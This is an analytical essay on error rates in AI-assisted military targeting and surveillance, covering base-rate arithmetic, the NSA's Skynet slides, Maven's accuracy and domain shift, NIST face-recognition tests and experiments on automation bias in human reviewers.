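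At 20 seconds per flag, one person could get through the list in 105 hours, or about 13 eight-hour shifts. A careful review of two hours per flag would take 37,800 hours, or about 47 shifts for each of 100 analysts. Unless the force hires more analysts, raises the threshold, or reviews only the flags it intends to act on soon, analysts will have to spend less time on each flag.

Civilian agencies face the same bottleneck. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) estimated from its respondents' answers that a false positive rate of 12.7 per cent would be justifiable in air travel. Across the European Union, that rate would require about 140,000 manual checks a day.

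In computer security, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that intrusion detectors need a very low false alarm rate to be useful. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still has no clear idea how low the rate must be, and recommends analysing false alarms as thoroughly as real detections. A targeting cell could do the same with the flags its reviewers reject. If 300 of the rejected flags turned out to be for taxi drivers, the developers would know which error to fix.

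### When the reviewer shares the machine's data

The figure of 80 per cent precision after review rests on the assumption that the reviewer is as likely to catch one false flag as another. This is doubtful if the reviewer and the classifier work from the same files. Suppose that 60 per cent of the false flags come from wrong records that the reviewer also relies on, such as a phone registered to someone who gave it away. The reviewer catches none of those 5,940 errors and 80 per cent of the other 3,960. This leaves 6,732 civilians on the list, and precision is about 55 per cent.

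A second reviewer would help less than expected for the same reason. If the two reviewers made errors independently and at the same rate, precision would rise from 80 to about 95 per cent. But a second reviewer who opens the same folder and reads the same phone record has no new evidence, and will mostly approve the same mistakes.

In May 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA (1999) admitted to its staff that it had misidentified the embassy as a Yugoslav military supply directorate, and that the Pentagon's extensive process for checking targets had not caught the error. According to *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, the embassy had moved in 1996, but the intelligence database had not been updated. A 1997 map still showed it at its old address, with an unidentified building on the new site. Checking the target against a database with the same gap could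 not have revealed the mistake. Tenet (1999), in *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, blamed procedural errors as well as the databases, so better records alone might not have prevented the bombing.

According to Wolf, a reviewer can look for false positives by checking whether the result seems plausible from the data the system used, or by applying information the system has not used. The second method is more likely to catch a bad record, but it usually takes longer. For the borrowed phone, it could mean asking a source who knows the household or watching who answers the phone.

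### Skynet

Skynet, an American program that scored phones in Pakistan, is a rare case in which a state's own error estimates have become public. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA). The analysts started with seven phones that they attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. They trained a model on six, tested whether it could find the seventh among other phones, and repeated this for each of the seven. For comparison, they used 100,000 phones picked at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

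At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phone numbers whose travel looked interesting. This cut the false positive rate to 0.008 per cent. They ran their classifiers on about 55 million phones.

Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, multiply an error rate of 0.18 per cent by 55 million and conclude that the program may have wrongly labelled up to 99,000 Pakistanis as terrorists. They note that even 0.008 per cent, an exceptionally good rate for a spam filter, is far from good when an error may lead to an accusation or a death. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives the same figure of 99,000.

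The multiplication is correct, but the figure is an upper estimate from the weaker model. The improved model would have flagged about 4,400 innocent phones. Both figures are for phones, not people. The slides show a ranked list and discuss the top 100 and top 500, but they don't show that the NSA acted on every phone above the threshold. In another set of slides from The Intercept, a "human in the loop" evaluates and prioritises the travel reports. Hosni and Vulpiani leave open whether any label led to a strike.

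Even so, 4,400 false flags are a lot when couriers are rare. At a detection rate of 50 per cent, there would have to be 8,800 courier phones among the 55 million for half of the flags to be right. If there were 1,000, about 10 per cent of the flags would be right. Narrowing 55 million phones to about 4,900 could help in deciding whose calls to look at next, but a flag would not come close to proving that somebody is a courier.

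The error rates are also uncertain. A rate of 0.008 per cent means eight phones out of 100,000, and the miss rate depends on seven known couriers. The results table in the copy of the slides from the ACLU, the American civil liberties group, shows that the "improved" model did slightly worse than the earlier one on a measure of how close to the top of the ranking the hidden couriers came.

The NSA's analysts were more encouraged by the top 500 phones, because 21 of them were already under surveillance. A random 500 would have contained fewer than one on average, so the ranking did far better than chance at finding such phones. But surveillance shows only that someone was already suspected, and the suspicion may have been wrong. Nobody outside the agency knows who used the other 479 phones, so those were not necessarily false positives.

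One of the top results was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. Hosni and Vulpiani write that the program gave him the highest probability of being a courier. The slide's claim is narrower. Of the phones that travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score was "probably" his. The slide also labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (2015). A journalist who meets militants in secret would travel and use his phone much as a courier does. Hosni and Vulpiani add that Zaidan was "linked" to al-Qaeda in the sense that he had contacts there, and they doubt that a classifier could distinguish such contact from membership.

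Zaidan already had a number on a terrorist watch list, so Skynet probably did not discover him. An analyst who checked his high score against the watch list would have seemed to find confirmation, but the score and the listing could both have come from the same reporting trips. The NSA declined to explain the listing. Zaidan later sued, believing that he was on an American "kill list". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) explains that the court found his claim too speculative, because a person in an intelligence database is not necessarily on a kill list. The court did not decide whether the label was right.

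### What the arithmetic leaves open

Outsiders rarely know the real base rate or error rates of a targeting system. RUSI says that nobody can fully verify the reports about Israel's systems without access to the systems themselves. The force using a system may not know its rates either, because it lacks verified cases. The figures for the hypothetical city therefore show what would follow from certain error rates, not how many civilians any real system has flagged.

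Forces also sometimes run a system on only part of the population. If analysts score only people who have visited a known militia compound, the base rate may be 50 per cent instead of 1, and far more of the flags will be right. But the gain would probably be smaller than the formula predicts. Civilians who visit the compound, such as cooks, relatives and delivery drivers, look more like fighters in the data than the average resident, so the system would wrongly flag more than 1 per cent of them.

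Analysts who searched a million people by hand would face the same base rate, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why AI must produce more false positives than people do. But without AI, analysts could never search that many people. Used well, the system in the city would let them concentrate on a group in which about half are fighters instead of one in a hundred.

Bayes' rule also suggests that the software could protect civilians if it were run after people had nominated targets. Suppose analysts nominate 1,000 people, 200 of whom are civilians, and the software rejects anyone it doesn't flag. With the same error rates as before, it would keep 720 of the 800 fighters and only two of the 200 civilians. Those error rates would apply only if the software had information that the analysts had not used.

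## Tests of recognition systems on crowded scenes

Unlike the invented error rates for the hypothetical city, real ones have been measured for easier tasks than telling a fighter from a civilian, such as finding people and vehicles in aerial images or matching a face to one on file. Software now does extremely well on clear photographs of faces. It does much worse on people who appear small, distant or half-hidden, as many do in drone footage of a city.

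### Finding people and vehicles from the air

A detector marks each object it finds with a box, a category and a confidence score. Researchers compare its boxes with boxes people drew by hand. They divide the area two boxes share by the total area they cover, which gives 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect fit. Under a common rule, a detection is correct if the category is right and this ratio is at least 0.5.

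Researchers usually measure overall performance by mean average precision. For each category, they rank the detections by confidence, then work down the list, noting what share of the detections so far are correct and what share of the real objects the model has found. Average precision combines these two shares in one number, and the final score is the mean across categories. A model scores 100 per cent only if it finds every object and ranks no false detection above a real one. Because the score reflects both shares, a model that scores 50 per cent has not necessarily found half the objects. *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection* (2026) also reports a stricter version, which averages scores across overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

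Small objects lower the score partly because they contain little detail, and partly because a small error in placing the box reduces the overlap more. If a box is three pixels too far right and three too low, its overlap with a pedestrian ten pixels wide and ten high is only 0.32, and the detection counts as a failure. The same error on a truck 100 pixels wide and high leaves an overlap of 0.89. Some of the failures recorded for small objects are therefore people whom the model detected but boxed slightly out of place.

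When two people stand shoulder to shoulder, many detectors treat the overlapping boxes around them as duplicates and delete one. Shadow reduces the contrast between a person and the ground. An oblique view shows more of people's bodies than a view from directly overhead, but cars and other people can hide them, and people farther from the camera appear smaller.

VisDrone, a set of drone images from 2019, is still a standard test. According to *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026), the VisDrone images come from 14 Chinese cities, and 68 per cent of the labelled objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. *HDMamba-YOLO* (2026) puts the share at about 60 per cent in the training images alone. That paper also uses AI-TOD, an aerial dataset with about 353,000 labelled objects, many of them only a few pixels in size. At that size a model may correctly detect a person, but neither software nor a human reviewer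 could tell what the person is holding.

Recent results on VisDrone are modest. *EFSI-DETR* (2026) lists scores for UAV-DETR, a detector designed for drone images. The larger version scores 51.1 per cent at the 0.5 overlap threshold and 31.5 per cent on the stricter average. The smaller scores 48.8 and 29.8 per cent.

*Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026) reports results for the 139 images in the VisDrone drone dataset that had at least 66 small objects each. Adding a component that preserves finer image detail helped the model find more small objects, place their boxes more accurately and mistake background for an object less often. The paper notes that only 10 per cent of objects in AU-AIR, another drone dataset, are small, so a good score there would be little evidence that a model works well on a packed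 street.

A force with sharper cameras, lower flights or larger models should score higher than this. Many of the models tested are small enough to run on a drone, and they often shrink each image to 640 by 640 pixels before analysing it. Shrinking a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 would reduce a person 30 pixels tall to about 10. VisDrone doesn't show whether people would do better than the software, because its correct answers are labels made by people.

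### The Maven figures and domain shift

In 2024 Bloomberg published a rare comparison with human analysts, reporting that the Pentagon's Maven programme identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions. *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* repeats the first two figures and says that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, but does not specify what the "objects" were. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of Bloomberg's article, which describes a 2020 exercise in which software scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target, and soldiers confirmed it. The percentages may not come from that exercise, and a decommissioned tank on an army base is much easier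 to identify than a man in a market.

Like "90 per cent accurate", "60 per cent correct" is ambiguous, and it comes without a false alarm rate. The comparison also does not show whether Maven and the analysts missed the same objects. If the figures are shares of objects found, and the misses were independent, Maven and the analysts together would have found about 94 per cent of the objects. A less accurate machine can therefore still help an analyst, if checking its false alarms does not take too long.

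*Point, click, destroy*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that models that had a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 per cent success rate in the Philippines. People in Afghanistan walked across dusty yellow ground, while those in the Philippines walked in front of thick green jungle.

This is an example of domain shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions in which a force uses it. A model may learn to recognise people partly by their contrast with the ground, which stops working when the ground looks different. Unlike a lower base rate, domain shift changes the error rates, and a force that moves a system to a new city could face both problems.

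Domain shift could also endanger civilians even when nobody mistakes them for fighters. If "success" here means the share of people found, a model that counts 70 of the 100 people on an Afghan street would count only 30 of 100 on a street in the Philippines. A commander who used the lower count to estimate the harm from a strike would greatly underestimate how many people were there.

Conditions can also change within one war. According to the review, Maven's algorithms performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A model trained on pictures of an intact district could do similarly badly after months of shelling. Retraining on local images can help, but a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to the review. People would probably have to collect and label these during the fighting.

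No comparable figures for Maven's current models appear to be public, so the older figures of 60 and 84 per cent cannot be used to judge what the Pentagon uses now. However, a 2026 review of Manson's book in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, suggested that the underlying AI still needed a few years to improve.

### Matching clear photographs

Public evidence on face recognition is much better because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, regularly tests commercial software. In a search, the software compares a new image with a gallery, the set of faces already on file. A miss occurs when the person is in the gallery but the software does not return them with a similarity score above the chosen threshold. A false alarm occurs when the software returns a match for someone who is not in the gallery.

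Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *NIST Symposium*, show how fast the software has improved at identifying people in photographs. In a gallery of 1.6 million people, with the threshold set to give a 1 per cent false alarm rate, one developer's 2018 algorithm missed 31 per cent of the people it should have found, while the same developer's 2023 algorithm missed less than 0.3 per cent. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15 per cent for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC.

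Progress since then has been uneven. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, found that accuracy on police mugshots had barely changed in three years, probably because few errors remained. Errors on a harder test, which compares visa photographs with pictures taken at the border, had fallen by a factor of about 1.5. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, reports that it cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent between its 2025 and 2026 submissions. It also ranked first in NIST's search of 12 million mugshots.

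These results depend on several conditions. Grother and colleagues say that a search with a leading algorithm will succeed if the person is in the gallery and the photograph is not too old, has not been manipulated and has few quality problems. Even then, relatives can cause false matches. When a gallery of 12 million people included Ngan, ten algorithms returned her as the closest match for a photograph of her sister, though with weak scores. A fighter's brother could be mistaken for him in the same way if an operator ignored the score.

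Grother and colleagues report that false match rates can also vary by a factor of 1,000 between demographic groups, even with good photographs. Rates tend to be higher for women, older people, and people from East Asia, South Asia and Africa, but some algorithms developed in China have their lowest rates on East Asian faces. More varied training data could therefore help. The differences matter most for watch lists, because almost nobody who passes the camera is on the list. A force could not use a low average false alarm rate to predict how often the software would wrongly match people in the city where it is used.

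People are an unreliable standard for judging recognition systems. Grother and colleagues call human ability to compare faces "variable and poor", citing a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues. In that study, trained forensic examiners did about as well as "super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural talent for faces. Ability varied widely within both groups, and a few individuals made no errors.

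### Faces in crowds and at a distance

Faces are harder to recognise in video because people turn their heads, walk behind others and do not pose. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best results from 2015 with those of 31 algorithms from 11 developers in 2024. The table gives the miss rate of the best algorithm in each year.

| Setting | Faces in gallery | False alarms allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
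|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 in 18 minutes of video | 9% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 in 10 hours | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 in 133 hours | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 in 48 hours | 35% | 5% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 100 in 12 hours | 62% | 20% |

This large improvement weakens any claim that crowds alone make face recognition fail. People in video journalism remain hard to recognise because they often face away from the camera and the gallery photographs are of mixed quality. A checkpoint camera, like those Israel has used for face recognition in Gaza, can film people close up, so its conditions are more like those at the boarding gate.

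At the concourse's rate of ten false alarms in 48 hours, 100 cameras would still produce about 500 a day. The test used only 50 volunteers each in the concourse and the arena, so a miss rate of 3 or 5 per cent is not a precise estimate for a whole city.

NIST gives credit if the software recognises a person at any point in a clip, even if it loses them and later treats them as someone new. This is reasonable for finding out whether a wanted person passed through a station, but it is not enough for an operator who has to follow one man through a crowd and be sure at the end that he is still following the same man.

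At long range, recognition systems still make many of the errors that developers have eliminated for close-up images. Hom and colleagues found that software could recognise cooperative people at 300 metres, even when warm, moving air distorted the picture, but that accuracy dropped significantly at 650 metres and beyond.

BRIAR, a research programme run by American intelligence, tries to improve on this by combining faces with body shape and the way people walk. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its systems, FarSight. The programme's videos include footage shot from up to 1,000 metres away and from drones flying as high as 400 metres. In a NIST test on difficult video from long distances or high angles, FarSight missed 32 per cent of the people it should have found, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Two commercial systems missed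 53 and 66 per cent. The galleries averaged only about 560 people, whereas the algorithm that missed less than 0.3 per cent on photographs searched 1.6 million.

If 10,000 people walked past such a system and ten were on the watch list, FarSight's error rates would give about seven correct matches and 100 false ones. The matches might be useful as leads, but any one of them would probably be wrong.

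The researchers' own test used gallery images closer to what a force might have in practice. FarSight missed 45 per cent of people when their faces were visible and 69 per cent when it had to rely mainly on body shape and walk. The previous version missed 79 and 91 per cent respectively. Even with faces hidden, the right person was among FarSight's top 20 candidates 91 per cent of the time. However, everyone searched for in that test was in the gallery, and a list of 20 contains at least 19 wrong people.

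FarSight also had problems before the recognition stage. Its main detector sometimes mistook traffic cones for people, so the researchers added a second detector to check the first. In one clip, the original tracking software swapped the identities of three people when they crossed paths, but an improved tracker did not. Even after a target had been correctly identified, a swap like this could lead to a strike on the person walking beside them.

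In one test, FarSight's image-restoration software reduced misses by only 2.5 percentage points, from 52.4 to 49.9 per cent. Liu and colleagues also warn that some restoration methods invent facial features, which can make one person look like another. A reviewer who sees only the restored image might find a false match more convincing.

*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of research, describes identifying people from aerial footage as very challenging even for humans. A reviewer watching the same footage may therefore be unable to correct the software's mistakes.

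### Recognising actions and intentions

Public tests are least helpful for working out what someone is trying to do, which is the task closest to a decision to attack. *IntentVLM* (2026) describes two tests for models that combine video with language. In one, IntentQA, a model receives a clip and a question about a person's intention, then selects one of five answers. In one example, someone points at something because they want a drink.

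A model that guesses among five possible answers will be right 20 per cent of the time. If it can rule out three absurd answers, guessing between the other two raises this to 50 per cent. The correct answer is always among the five, which is seldom true of a real surveillance video. If a video shows a man digging beside a road at night for ten minutes, the best answer may be that nobody can tell from the video. A test for military use would have to reward a model for giving that answer and penalise confident guesses.

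The second test, Inst-IT Bench, has 1,001 questions about 206 videos and 1,036 about 338 images. The questions refer to individual people and objects by identification number, so they test whether a model can connect an action with the right person, which is important in a crowd. But a model could correctly answer that person 4 handed a bag to person 7 without knowing whether the bag contained ammunition.

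Neither test measures how often a model mistakes ordinary behaviour for hostile behaviour on a crowded street in wartime. The argument that multimodal models will identify fighters better because they can use more context is plausible, but there is still no evidence of this kind for or against it.

### What benchmarks leave out

VisDrone's ten categories are all types of people or vehicles, such as "pedestrian", "bus" and "bicycle". A perfect detector would correctly give a fighter in jeans and a shopkeeper the same label. Since legal status is not visible, a detector with a higher score on this test would be no better at telling the two apart.

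Researchers also test many models on the same 548 VisDrone validation images. If they keep only the designs that do well on those images, scores can rise partly because the models suit that particular set. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) describes a related problem, "target performance mismatch", in which a system performs differently in use than on research data. Its tests sort video by mission, such as recognition from drones or without a full view of the face. A commander would learn more from results sorted this way than from a single average score.

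People in test videos usually have little reason to hide, whereas fighters often try to avoid recognition. Test scores may therefore overstate how many fighters a system would find. Civilians who are not hiding would remain easy to detect, so civilians could make up a larger share of the people the system flags than its test results suggest.

More realistic tests have their own limits. Grother and colleagues explain that tests on stored images are cheap and repeatable, but leave out what people do with the results. Trials with volunteers can include a human operator, but time and cost limit them to hundreds of people. Tests of a system in real use can measure its actual performance, but "you don't know who is an impostor, and may not find out". Armed forces, too, may not find out whether the people they flag were correctly identified.

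Armed forces rarely allow public tests of the models they use. They have good reasons to keep some details secret, since an enemy could exploit a known weakness. But NIST already keeps its test images private and runs companies' software without seeing how it works. Testers could use a similar arrangement to measure a military model's error rates in different cities and weather without revealing its design.

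## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

A force that uses a decision-support system relies on human reviewers to catch the system's mistakes. As the arithmetic of review showed, a reviewer makes a target list more accurate only by rejecting a larger share of the civilians on it than of the fighters. Researchers have measured how well people spot a machine's errors, but mostly in tasks with a known right answer, such as those involving aircraft or medical scans.

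Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it when it is right. A reviewer with automation bias might approve an incorrect flag, or overlook a family in a courtyard because the software did not mark them.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised five times with feedback, then completed ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some features partly or entirely hidden.

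After most rounds, an adviser gave an answer, and participants could then keep or change their own. The researchers described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience of using it. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25 per cent for those with middling scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding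 of it. Someone who has used a few AI tools may feel able to judge the advice without knowing how such tools go wrong.

These differences are modest, and switching is not always a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so it was often sensible to listen to an adviser with "extensive testing and training". Whether the switches helped is better evidence of over-reliance. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little AI background corrected an error in about half of their switches and introduced one in the other half. Those with the most background corrected an error in nearly 70 per cent of theirs.

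The evidence is weaker at both ends of the curve. People with the least background still switched more often than those with the most, so they were averse to algorithms only compared with the middle group. Few people were real experts, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Because the survey compared different people at one time, it did not test whether a short course in AI would make a reviewer more trusting, although the curve is a reason for militaries to check.

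### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

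| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with advice from an algorithm | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer after correct advice, as a share of those rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The lower error rates, 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for civilians, are each group's errors (20 and 143) divided by all its easier rounds with algorithmic advice. In about half of those rounds the advice was right, so nobody could make this error. The higher rates come from a statistical model of 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. They are roughly double the lower rates because the model excludes rounds with correct advice.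 The higher rates are the better guide to how often a false label would persuade someone, although the cadets' true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 4.4 and 12.1 per cent.

Cadets were therefore less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain this, because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and making decisions with serious consequences. Cadets were also more sceptical of AI, with more disagreeing than agreeing that it is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while most civilians with an opinion agreed. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. This description made little difference to the comparable civilians.

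The experiment cannot separate the effect of this education from that of selection. West Point chooses its students, and those who took the test had volunteered. Cadets were also much better at the task before they received any advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But in their model, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, so it is harder to attribute the gap to the cadets' greater knowledge of AI.

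Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often. Algorithm aversion can be just as dangerous as automation bias, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988. However, the study counted advice as rejected whenever someone did not change their answer. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received advice from an algorithm in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it appears to include those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the algorithm agreed. If so, the reported rejection rate of 44.4 per cent greatly overstates how often cadets refused a correction. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may have kept an answer simply because they were confident in it.

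There are other reasons not to apply these rates to targeting in a city. In this test, the shape of an aircraft's wings shows which side it belongs to, but no visible feature shows that for a man in a crowd. The participants were not under fire, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so part of the gap between them may reflect people's greater contact with AI by 2025. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the test does not show whether a cadet would notice an enemy aircraft, or a school, that the software had failed to mention.

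### Other military experiments

Two experiments from 2025 used tasks closer to surveillance. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* studied people who searched for undersea threats while software highlighted areas likely to contain one. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that people can interact in complex ways with even simple aids like this, for instance when they do not know how reliable the aid is.

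In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, a simulated system labelled satellite data as containing troops or not. It was right 67 per cent of the time in one condition and 84 per cent in the other, but the researchers did not tell participants these figures. Participants could ask to see three pieces of the underlying data and the system's stated confidence, or accept the label without looking. An analyst with a queue of flags faces a similar choice. But the researchers designed the task to study how trust changes, not to measure how many false labels people catch.

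### Reliable machines and rare errors

About half of the advice in the aircraft tests was wrong. An armed force would be unlikely to keep a system that bad at such a simple task, but people may check a better system less carefully, because checking seems like a waste of time after a long run of correct labels. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of earlier experiments cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

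Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to verify. Researchers had once thought that it happened mainly to busy people, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency when other tasks competed with the machine for a person's attention. Even an analyst with no other duties might therefore rely too much on a machine's judgement that someone is a courier, which is much harder to verify than the shape of a wing.

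More automation can also leave people less prepared for its failures. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which greater automation reduced workload and improved routine performance. But people understood the situation less well and did worse when they had to take over after a failure. This is a reason for caution as systems such as Maven move from marking objects to suggesting what to do about them.

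People also miss targets more often when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists similar results for driving hazards, baggage and medical images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the problem also affects radiologists and airport screeners, so training does not remove it.

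*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one, so they find fewer real targets but also raise fewer false alarms. The effect on civilians depends on what the analyst is looking for. An analyst who searches street video for a rare fighter may miss him, but may also be less likely to mistake a shopkeeper for one. An analyst who checks a mostly correct list of suspects for civilians may miss more of them, because the civilians are now the rare targets.

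A more accurate machine can still be worth having even if it makes its reviewer less watchful. In the hypothetical city, the strict threshold put 495 civilians on the list and the middle one put 9,900. Suppose the reviewer of the strict list missed 30 per cent of the civilians, while the reviewer of the middle list, where about half of the names were civilians, missed only 7 per cent. About 149 civilians would remain on the strict list and 693 on the middle one. Laboratory miss rates may not carry over to targeting, but the strict list's reviewer would have to miss a far larger share of civilians than the middle list's reviewer before the advantage disappeared.

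Errors of omission are a separate danger because the analyst has no flag to review. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that people using prescribing software missed mistakes that it gave no alert about, and also acted on alerts that were wrong. Correct alerts, however, greatly reduced prescribing errors. Software that marks schools and clinics near a proposed strike could help in the same way, but it could also make analysts more likely to overlook a clinic that it has not marked.

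In other experiments, people trusted good machines too little. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that some people expect a machine to be perfect and overreact when it makes a mistake. It also cites evidence that an aid may be worse than none if it is right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. The less reliable system in the satellite experiment was below that range.

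### When a team beats its better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare very different tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

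The result depended on who was better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI classified 73 per cent of bird pictures correctly and people 81 per cent, while together they reached 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent, but together they reached 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

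In the older figures for Maven, analysts were more accurate than the software, as people were with the bird pictures, so the two together might have done better than either alone. Matching clear photographs of faces may now be more like the hotel reviews, because the best software outperforms many people. Someone who overrules the software's match because the faces look different to them could easily introduce a mistake.

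A force may still have reason to keep a human reviewer when software scores higher. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that law or ethics sometimes rules out full automation. The relevant comparison is then with people working alone, and people usually did better with AI than without it. An overall accuracy score can also count all errors equally. A team that wrongly clears ten fighters and approves one civilian as a target makes more errors than a machine that makes five of each kind, but it puts fewer civilians in danger.

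### Judging before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Kunar tested this with students she had trained to find cancers in breast scans. One scan in ten contained a cancer, and software drew a red box around suspicious areas. It put the box in the right place for 60 per cent of the cancers, put it in the wrong place for 20 per cent, and drew no box for the other 20 per cent.

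In the first experiment, students sometimes saw the boxes immediately and sometimes gave their own answer first and could then ask to see them. They asked on only 34 per cent of trials. They missed 32 per cent of cancers when the boxes were optional and 26 per cent when they appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17 per cent with optional boxes and 30 per cent with automatic ones. In the second experiment, students answered first and then always saw the boxes. They missed fewer cancers than with automatic boxes, particularly when the box was in the wrong place, and raised no more false alarms. The improvement seems to have come from requiring the second look instead of leaving it to the students.

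Answering first did not help doctors whose AI was failing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in tests. During the experiment, it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat also did not match the sound.

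Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first set to 58 per cent in the last. In the last set, participants who had to answer before seeing the advice gave the right final answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. The initial answers of those who answered first had not become less accurate, so their final accuracy fell because they abandoned correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Their confidence in their own judgement also declined sooner than their trust in the AI. Only 12.5 per cent of participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5 per cent said so when the researchers asked about changes.

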